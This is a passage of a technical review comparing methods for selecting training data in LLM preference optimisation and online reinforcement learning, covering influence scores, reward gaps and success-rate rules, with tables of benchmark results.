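| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

The combined method used 52 to 64 per cent of the pairs. Compared with training on all pairs, it raised the win rate by a relative 13.58 per cent, or about 9 percentage points, on average over all models, both losses and four benchmarks.

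The external reward model achieved more than half of the gain in the table. It had only 1.4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might achieve more of it. The combined gap of Huang and colleagues, which favours pairs with a large external gap and a small implicit one, was also competitive on one of the two models tested. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it trailed Zhang and colleagues' method by 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B and by 6.4 on Llama-3.1-8B.

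#### What produced the gain

Exact gradients brought no clear benefit over the forward-pass version. On Pythia-410M, the exact truncated influence function scored 86.2 on AlpacaEval and the forward-pass version 85.2, but on the UltraFeedback test the exact function scored 85.4 and the forward-pass version 86.1.

The query set seemed to help the larger models. On AlpacaEval, selecting by loss difference alone gave win rates of 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 68.1 for Qwen3-8B. Selecting by implicit gap alone gave 77.3 and 63.9, no better than training on all the pairs. On the Pythia models, the two scores worked about equally well. These single-score selections kept 70 to 80 per cent of the data, more than the combined method did, so we can't tell from them how much of the combined method's lead comes from stricter filtering.

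With symmetric cut-offs, keeping 80 per cent of the pairs by one score drops a tenth at each end. The final method is therefore much milder than the experiment with thirds suggests, and it still trains on most of the high-scoring pairs. As a check, the researchers trained models on only the discarded pairs. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.2, compared with 78.4 on the full data. But the discarded pairs came from both ends of the ranking, so this result doesn't show that the high-scoring ones were harmful.

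The method also had access to 12,227 query pairs that the baselines didn't use, but when Zhang and colleagues added those pairs to the training data, the Llama-3.1-8B score fell from 78.4 to 73.2. Such a large drop after adding similar pairs from the same dataset suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run, which makes leads of two or three points in the table less secure. The cut-offs are another reason for caution, because the researchers treated them as settings to tune and plotted the effect of different cut-offs on the same four benchmarks.

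Using fewer pairs didn't reduce total training either. The method needs a warm-up epoch on the full training set, then training on the query set, then two epochs on the selected pairs. If the auxiliary model trains for one epoch and the selection keeps 64 per cent, the models process about 124,000 pairs, compared with 98,000 for two epochs on the full set.

#### Wrong labels in the query set

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the labels of 10 to 40 per cent of the query pairs. Performance fell as the share of reversed labels grew, but in many cases it was still better than with training on all the data.

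The DPO gradient shows why random label errors do limited damage. If a share $r$ of the query labels is wrong, a query pair with implicit gap $z$ has an average weight of $\sigma(-z) - r$. Early in training, when gaps are near zero, 40 per cent wrong labels reduce every pair's weight from about 0.5 to 0.1. The average query gradient becomes shorter but hardly changes direction, so the ranking of candidates stays much the same. Errors matter more once the model has learned the pairs, because at the same error rate a query pair with a gap of 1 would have a weight of −0.13. Random errors also do less harm than a consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, which would change the gradient's direction.

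### The case for large gaps, tested

Studies that use only reward gaps disagree about which pairs to keep. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that large gaps worked best. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained an initial reward model, ranked the pairs by the absolute value of its reward gap, and trained a new reward model on the top 40 to 90 per cent. The new reward model then guided reinforcement learning of the language model. In a separate test, they used implicit gaps and trained with DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with the responses that the human annotators had chosen:

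| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset | Share of pairs in the large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B with DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 60% |

The table shows the best result among several subset sizes, so it overstates how well both kinds of subset typically perform. Lin and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps first, and the resulting reward models were less than 50 per cent accurate, which is worse than guessing.

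Wrong labels are the likely reason. The researchers asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time on the 20 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83 per cent of the time on the 20 per cent with the largest gaps.

Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. It concerns the error from giving each pair a single yes-or-no label instead of a probability. For a pair with preference probability $p$ and gap $z$, the squared error in the loss is $(1-p)^2 z^2$. They average $(1-p)^2$ and $z^2$ separately and draw their conclusion from the first factor, which shrinks as the gap grows, even though the second grows. If $p = \sigma(z)$, the product is zero at a gap of 0, peaks near 1.3 and then falls, so by this measure the pairs with the very smallest gaps would cause almost no error.

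Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also favour large gaps but require them from more than one source. They convert each gap into a probability that the label is right and combine the probabilities as if the sources were independent. Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so one low probability can push a pair well down the ranking. Models trained on the 10 per cent of UltraFeedback they selected scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark, than models trained on the full dataset.

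They had good reason to combine sources, because external and implicit gaps correlated only weakly. Some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative external ones. Implicit gaps from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, by contrast, correlated strongly with each other. Their rule and that of Huang and colleagues agree about external gaps but disagree about implicit ones.

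### Overly difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and do harm. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into random halves, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute its loss on the pairs in the other half.
2. Repeat with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
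3. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train on them from easiest to hardest.

On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 12.5 per cent with ordinary DPO to 28.9 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 15.5 to 25.3 per cent. Correcting for response length reduced the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. They took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper. In their own runs with four models on UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered performance by 9.4 per cent. Once those pairs were removed, random order worked about as well as easy-to-hard order.

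#### Were the difficult pairs mislabelled?

Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs, to test whether they were simply wrong, didn't prevent the decline. Most of those labels therefore weren't wrong, but they could still be close to random, because if half of them are wrong, reversing them all leaves half wrong. A more selective test gives stronger evidence against mislabelling as the explanation. Reversing only the labels that disagreed with a good reward model's ranking raised the length-corrected win rate of Mistral-7B from 15.1 to just 15.4 per cent.

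Gao and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends on a model's capacity. With Qwen-2.5 models on a smaller, cleaner dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The ranking of pairs depended less on the model. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned held-out pairs in much the same order, and a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking helped a larger model only slightly less than the larger model's own ranking did. Zhang and colleagues emphasise differences between models more, because they found that selections overlapped more within a model family than between families. A ranking from a related model may therefore be a fair but imperfect substitute.

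#### A gap rule that estimates influence

Selective DPO looks like a reward-gap rule, because a low DPO loss means a large positive implicit gap, but it is also a loss-difference method. At the reference model, every gap is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. A pair's loss after training on the other half of the data is therefore log 2 minus the drop from that training. Ranking pairs by lowest loss is the same as ranking them by loss difference, with the other half as the query set. To first order, the method keeps the half of the pairs with the most influence on preferences in general.

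This makes Selective DPO's success relevant to the experiment with thirds. It did well even though it keeps the highest-scoring pairs, which is a further reason to doubt that high influence is harmful in itself. However, the two studies used different models and amounts of data, and Selective DPO mixes high-scoring pairs with more moderate ones. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too small a share of the easiest pairs lowered performance.

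### The case for small gaps, tested

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reached the opposite conclusion. Its experiments kept the 10 per cent of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, as measured by a Llama-3 model that had already been trained on preferences. The pairs came from four datasets and were used to train two other models, a 2-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the language model's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO. The last column is for Selective DPO, limited to the same budget.

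| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% | Selective DPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

Selecting for small reward gaps came first or tied for first on all four datasets, but it beat random choice by only 1.1 points on average. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 18 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the consistency across datasets is better evidence than any single row.

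Pairs with small reward gaps trained a better reward model than random pairs did on all four datasets, by 2.5 points on average, but they beat the full data on only one. The overall scores also don't show a large loss on Skywork, where the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions was 84 per cent after training on all the data, 63 per cent with random pairs and 61 per cent with the smallest-gap pairs.

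### Reconciling the results

The formula for a pair's expected weight showed that large external gaps and small implicit gaps can both be good signs. Some of these results therefore conflict less than they appear to, and Lin and colleagues could be right about external gaps even if small implicit gaps are also useful.

The budget also explains part of the disagreement. Selective DPO normally keeps half of the data. Cutting that to 10 per cent leaves mostly pairs that the model would learn even if it were trained on almost any other data, and Gao and colleagues had themselves seen worse results in that range.

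The datasets also differ. *ξ-DPO* (2026) modifies the DPO loss so that pairs with very large gaps count for less, and the cut-off it needed depended on the size of the gaps in the data. On data with small gaps, the best cut-off was the 95th percentile, and raising it to the 99.9th sharply reduced performance and made the model repeat itself. On data with large gaps, the 99.9th percentile worked better than the 95th.

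Different measures of a preference pair's difficulty can disagree. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), pairs with a larger difference in rating between the two responses also tended to have a larger reward-model gap. But their responses tended to be closer together according to a text-embedding model, although one might expect responses of very different quality to be further apart.

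Studies still disagree about whether preference data with large or small implicit reward gaps works better. Large gaps worked best for Deng and colleagues, for Gao and colleagues, and in the DPO test of Lin and colleagues, while small gaps worked best in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. The reported gains are much larger for large gaps, but they come from different benchmarks and baselines, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable.

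#### Difficulty with an oracle

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, 2026) tried to separate difficulty from the factors that confound these comparisons. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model that is correct by definition, and measured difficulty by the gap between the rewards it gives the two responses. A small gap therefore means that the responses are close in quality, not that the reward model has made a mistake.

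Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones for both reward models and language models trained with DPO, particularly with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20 per cent often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute. Easier pairs kept their advantage when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

This is the best evidence in the dispute about external gaps, because it rules out errors in the gap as an explanation. It also supports Gao and colleagues' view that small models have more trouble with difficult pairs. But it doesn't settle the dispute about implicit gaps, because a pair that is easy for an oracle can still be new to the model, and so have a large external gap but a small implicit one.

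Influence should have its greatest advantage over a rule that finds correct labels when the query set is about one narrow behaviour, because a correctly labelled pair could then easily be irrelevant or harmful. These contests also leave that case untested. Their goal is better responses in general, and in the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues the query pairs came from the same dataset as the candidates. If most correctly labelled pairs point roughly in the query direction, a rule that finds correct labels will also find influential pairs.

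### Pruning a reward model's training data

The benefit of influence can also be very small. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) used influence to remove harmful pairs from a reward model's training data. The data came from TL;DR, a collection of human judgements about pairs of summaries. To save computation, they kept about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and left out the original texts.

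They trained Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA, which left about 1.2 million trainable parameters, few enough to compute influence with an iterative estimate of the inverse Hessian, using a damping of 0.01. They averaged each training pair's influence over 100 query pairs, removed the pairs with the worst averages, and retrained the reward model from scratch.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias got their best result by removing 10 per cent of the training pairs. Accuracy was 1.5 per cent higher than with the full data, which is 10 to 15 more correct answers on their 1,000 test pairs. The standard error of a single accuracy figure between 55 and 75 per cent is about 1.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance, and they report that it isn't statistically significant.

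They also tried plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. For removing harmful pairs, it did about as well as random removal. They suggest that curvature matters more for finding harmful pairs than for finding helpful ones. This is doubtful because, in their other measurements, the two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were the worst, so removing those pairs should have had similar effects. The difference between the methods may therefore be noise, like the gain itself.

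The methods had much larger effects when used to remove helpful pairs. Removing the 30 per cent of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, and removing the same share by influence reduced it to about 56 per cent. Both methods had therefore found pairs that the reward model needed. Finding them doesn't by itself improve a model trained on the full dataset, because that model already learns from them. Pruning can improve the model only by removing harmful pairs, and in this dataset their harm was too small to measure with 1,000 test pairs.

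## Contests in online reinforcement learning

In the contests so far, the training text existed before selection began, but in online reinforcement learning the model writes it during training. The model samples several answers to a problem, a checker assigns each answer a reward, and the update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A candidate example is therefore a problem without a fixed response, and its gradient depends on which answers the model samples and what rewards they receive. Both change as the model learns, so influence scores computed earlier become outdated.

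### The gradient of a problem

Most of the work on reasoning problems uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model $\pi$ samples $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to a problem $x$, and each answer gets a reward $r_j$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. With $\bar r$ for the group's mean reward and $s$ for its standard deviation, the gradient of the problem is

$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat A_j\, \nabla\log\pi(y_j|x), \qquad \hat A_j = \frac{r_j-\bar r}{s}$$

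The number $\hat A_j$ is the answer's advantage. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. With two answers, one right and one wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1, so $g$ is half the gradient difference of a preference pair. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient $g$, averaged over the answers the model might sample, points in the same direction as $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem. Dividing by $s$ changes only the gradient's length. The proof leaves out two common additions to GRPO that limit how far the model moves. Alignment between a candidate's gradient and the query gradient therefore predicts a rise in expected accuracy on the query problems. In supervised fine-tuning,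 it predicts a drop in the query loss, which can happen without a rise in accuracy.

### Two rules that use only rewards

The main alternatives to gradient-based selection use only the model's success rate on each problem. Dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced, discards every problem whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The discarded problems have no gradient, so the rule mainly keeps the batch from shrinking as the model masters more problems.

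Whether dynamic sampling keeps a problem depends partly on chance. With eight answers per problem, it keeps a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time in about a third of attempts, and one that the model solves half the time almost always. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and samples more answers to hard problems instead. Results for dynamic sampling are mixed. In the DAPO experiments, it reached the same performance faster, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it kept accuracy lower after about step 75 and required more computation per step.

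The half-solved rule goes further and prefers problems with a success rate close to 50 per cent. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) supports the rule with a theorem that the expected gradient size peaks at 50 per cent. *DARE* (2026) uses a less strict version that chooses half-solved problems most often but gives every problem some chance of being chosen.

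A success rate, like a reward gap in fixed preference data, contains no information about gradient direction. It can't even be used to tell a useful gradient from noise. Suppose a coin flip decides each reward. The chance of a reward is one half whatever the model does, so $\nabla p$ is zero and the model can learn nothing from the problem. Yet any sample of answers gives a nonzero gradient, because some answers are rewarded and others aren't. The expected size of the gradient includes this noise, so such a problem is ideal under the half-solved rule.

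### How GradAlign selects problems

GradAlign needs a small set of query problems with trustworthy answers. In its standard setting, it works as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to each query problem from the current model, compute each problem's gradient, and average them to get the query gradient.
2. Sample 16 answers to each of 5,120 candidate problems and compute their gradients in the same way.
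3. Score each candidate by the cosine between its gradient and the query gradient, and keep the top quarter.
4. Train for ten steps on the selected problems, with 128 problems per step and 128 answers to each.
5. Start again with the updated model, new answers and a new query gradient.

Yang and colleagues left out the Hessian because each problem is used for only a few updates before the next selection. They chose the cosine over the dot product partly because it separated good problems from noisy ones more clearly.

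### The coin-flip test

Yang and colleagues tested which rules could detect useless rewards by training Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics and replacing the rewards for half the problems with coin flips. The query set was AMC22, which contains competition problems from 2022. The accuracy column averages results on later competitions, AMC23 and AIME.

| Rule | Coin-flip problems among those selected, at the start | After 100 steps | Accuracy after 100 steps |
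|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4 |
| LearnAlign | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2 |
| Half-solved | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2 |

The half-solved rule did far worse than random choice because it preferentially selected the corrupted problems. Dynamic sampling would not have removed them either, since 16 coin-flip rewards are almost never all the same. LearnAlign compares candidates' gradients with one another, without a query set. At the start it achieved about half of GradAlign's reduction in corrupted problems, so part of the signal is that the gradients of sound problems point in similar directions. After 100 steps, LearnAlign's reduction had almost disappeared.

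The share of corrupted problems among those GradAlign selected also rose. This is likely because the model had solved more of the sound problems, which then had little or no gradient, while the problems with coin-flip rewards kept producing mixed rewards.

In their work on LESSER, Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection step on a smaller scale, to test whether output-layer gradients, which need only a forward pass, could replace full ones. From 512 candidates, half of them with coin-flip rewards, each method chose 128:

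| Method | Corrupted problems chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 35 | 27.3% |
| Output-layer gradients | 38 | 29.7% |
| Random (expected) | 64 | 50% |
| Half-solved | 111 | 86.7% |

The two gradient methods differ by three problems, which is well within chance, and both are far below 64. They had 64 sampled answers per problem, four times as many as in GradAlign's standard setting.

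This is the clearest case in which reward statistics lead to bad selections, but random rewards are also the easiest bad rewards to detect from gradients, since their average gradient is zero. A judge that consistently favours long answers would produce a consistent gradient, and GradAlign might keep problems graded this way if longer answers also scored well on the query set.

### Finding one task in a mixed pool

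Another experiment tested whether the methods could select problems from one narrow task, the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Yang and colleagues mixed 4,000 Countdown problems with 30,000 others, kept 5 per cent of the candidates in each round, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. After 50 steps, the model scored 34.0 on unseen Countdown problems with GradAlign, 28.2 with LearnAlign, 15.2 with the half-solved rule and 10.4 with random choice. At the start, Countdown problems made up 93 per cent of GradAlign's selection. They made up only 8 per cent of the half-solved rule's selection, because the model solved so few of them before training. With only ten query problems, GradAlign still gave a score of 32.7.

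Zhang and colleagues built a similar pool and ran each method with two random seeds. Output-layer gradients and full gradients led to the same final accuracy. With output-layer gradients, the model took 15 steps to reach the accuracy that random selection reached after 50. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the two kinds of gradient also led to similar selections, with a 69 per cent overlap in the first round. This may be because each problem's gradient averages over 16 answers.

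The saving is smaller when the answers sampled for scoring are included. Each selection round takes about 85,000 answers and each training step about 16,000. Reaching step 15 takes two selection rounds, so the total is about 416,000 answers, roughly half the 819,000 for 50 steps on random problems.

A stronger objection is that Countdown problems are easy to recognise from their text. Each round's 5,120 candidates included about 600 of them, more than twice the 256 selected, so a keyword filter could have filled every round with Countdown problems alone. Neither study compares gradients with a text search, so although the experiment shows that gradients can be used to find the right task where success rates can't, it doesn't show that gradients are necessary.

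The third GradAlign experiment is closer to ordinary practice and has smaller gains. The pool was WebInstruct, a collection of 808,000 problems from the web, many of them too easy to be useful. The table gives test accuracy after 100 steps:

| Test | GradAlign | Random | Half-solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 35.7 | 35.5 | 31.6 |
| TheoremQA | 59.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| AMC23 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
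| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 57.9 | 57.1 | 55.1 |

GradAlign came first on all five tests, but on three of them it beat random selection by about a point or less. Yang and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so GradAlign's consistent ranking is stronger evidence than any single lead. They also trained directly on the AMC22 query problems, which raised accuracy on AMC22 but not on the later competitions.

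### How many answers a score needs

Sampling makes these gradients much noisier than those of a fixed example. Yang and colleagues scored the same problems twice, with new answers each time, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. If the two sets have independent errors, a correlation of 0.30 implies that each set has a correlation of about 0.55 with the true scores. GradAlign normally uses 16 answers per candidate, half the smallest number tested.

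Yang and colleagues consider a moderate correlation sufficient because only the ranking matters. The results above give this view some support, since errors partly average out over the 1,280 problems in a selection. However, the noise still reduces the gain.

More answers would help, but generating them takes the most time. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 320 seconds to generate a batch of answers, while a forward and backward pass on a batch took 36. Yang and colleagues put GradAlign's overhead at about 65 per cent of the computation for training, but they counted arithmetic operations, and generation is slower than its operation count suggests. Output-layer gradients cut the scoring time per round from 63 to 18 minutes, but they save less here than in supervised fine-tuning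 because the model still has to generate all the answers first.

### How quickly scores go stale

CROPI, a method by Zhu and colleagues, avoids generating new answers by sampling answers to every problem once, from the untrained model. Every 200 steps, it recomputes the gradients of those old answers under the current model, giving more weight to tokens that have become more probable, and selects the best 10 per cent of problems for the next phase. At step 200, the gradients from old and new answers had a cosine similarity above 0.6 for 40 of 50 test problems. However, the old answers can't reflect anything the model has since learned to do, and a problem that the untrained model always failed never gets a gradient.

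The comparison with scores computed only once is the best available test of staleness. All the runs below used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the average on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, after 1,000 steps.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 10% by influence, rescored every 200 steps | 70.26 |
| All problems | 69.42 |
| Fixed 10%, chosen by success rate (two rules) | 69.07 and 69.26 |
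| Top 10% by influence, scored once | 68.70 |
| Random 10%, redrawn every 200 steps | 68.04 |
| Dynamic sampling | 66.09 |

Influence scores computed once did slightly worse than simple success-rate rules, but recomputing them every 200 steps put influence first. Changing the problems during training can't by itself explain the gain, because the random selection also changed every 200 steps and did worst among the 10 per cent selections. The margins are small, and influence beat training on all the problems by less than a point. For the MATH query set, the current model solved 75 per cent of the top-ranked problems at the start and 87 per cent later in training, so the selected problems were not ones it solved about half the time.

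Even a freshly computed score covers only the next update. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the effect of single training samples over later rounds in simulated control tasks. In a lunar-landing game, some samples that steadied the lander looked harmful at first but improved its later behaviour. The researchers therefore carried each sample's effect through the later updates, as unrolling does. To test the resulting scores, they removed groups of samples and retrained over two rounds. For two simulated walking robots, the scores' rank correlations with the retraining results were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for one-step scores.

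Rege warned that an update also changes the data collected later, but adding that effect to the estimate left the correlations in this test almost unchanged. Two rounds leave little time for such changes to build up, and Liu and colleagues do not establish when the effect might dominate. In a test with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, they used the longer-range scores to remove harmful samples. Toxicity fell more than three times as fast as in standard training, and more than twice as fast as with the one-round scores from *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the first study to apply data attribution to online reinforcement learning.

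### Filtering answers during training from human feedback

When a language model is trained to be harmless or helpful, no checker can mark its answers right or wrong, so the reward comes from a reward model, whose mistakes become part of the training signal. Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful samples in simple games had badly wrong advantages, such as a poor move that the algorithm rated as good. In *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a method called InfOES to look for similar errors in language models.

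InfOES scores individual samples, each a prompt with one answer and its reward, instead of whole problems. In every round, the current model answers eight query prompts that represent the goal. The query gradient is the gradient that would make the model's better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. InfOES scores each new training sample by the dot product of its gradient with the query gradient, discards the 15 per cent of samples with the lowest scores, and trains on the rest.

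The samples with low scores were either irrelevant, such as an algebra problem when the goal was harmlessness, or relevant but given the wrong reward. For example, the model answered a prompt about how to humiliate someone with a joke by giving advice about kindness and respect, but the reward model gave the answer a negative reward. A reward-based rule cannot detect this error.

Gong and colleagues tested InfOES with two models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Alpaca-7B, three reinforcement-learning algorithms and three sets of prompts. InfOES raised the average test reward in 34 of 36 comparisons with standard training, and matched standard training's best result in about 20 per cent fewer steps. The gains were largest when the prompts mixed several subjects. With PPO on the mixed prompts, InfOES raised TinyLlama's harmlessness reward from 2.41 to 2.92 and cut total training time, including scoring,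 by 11 per cent.

They also trained on only the top or bottom quarter of samples by influence, which tests the sign of the prediction more directly:

| Training samples | TinyLlama-1.1B: reward | Alpaca-7B: reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | −3.08 | −2.21 |
| Lowest quarter | −4.49 | −2.53 |
| Random quarter | −2.04 | −1.29 |
| Highest quarter | −1.76 | −0.82 |

Training on the lowest-scoring quarter of samples left both models worse than no training at all. The scores therefore identified samples that were harmful as a group, even though each score estimates the effect of only one training step.

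The average rewards are a less reliable measure of quality, because the language models were also trained to score well on a reward model. Gong and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare answers as well. InfOES won more of these comparisons than it lost against every rival selection method, including a rule that favours prompts with a high variance in reward. However, on two of the three sets of prompts, about half the comparisons with that rule were ties.

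The method depends heavily on its eight query prompts. Replacing one with a random prompt from the mixed set lowered the harmlessness reward from 2.92 to 2.83, and replacing two lowered it to 2.60. With four replaced, the reward was 2.36, slightly below the 2.41 of standard training. GradAlign has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues warn that a query set from the wrong task would steer it towards the wrong problems.

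The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model would solve more of the problems in a typical pool outright, so fewer would have any gradient to compare. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in their games near the end of training, when most influence scores settled near zero and the ranking was mostly noise.
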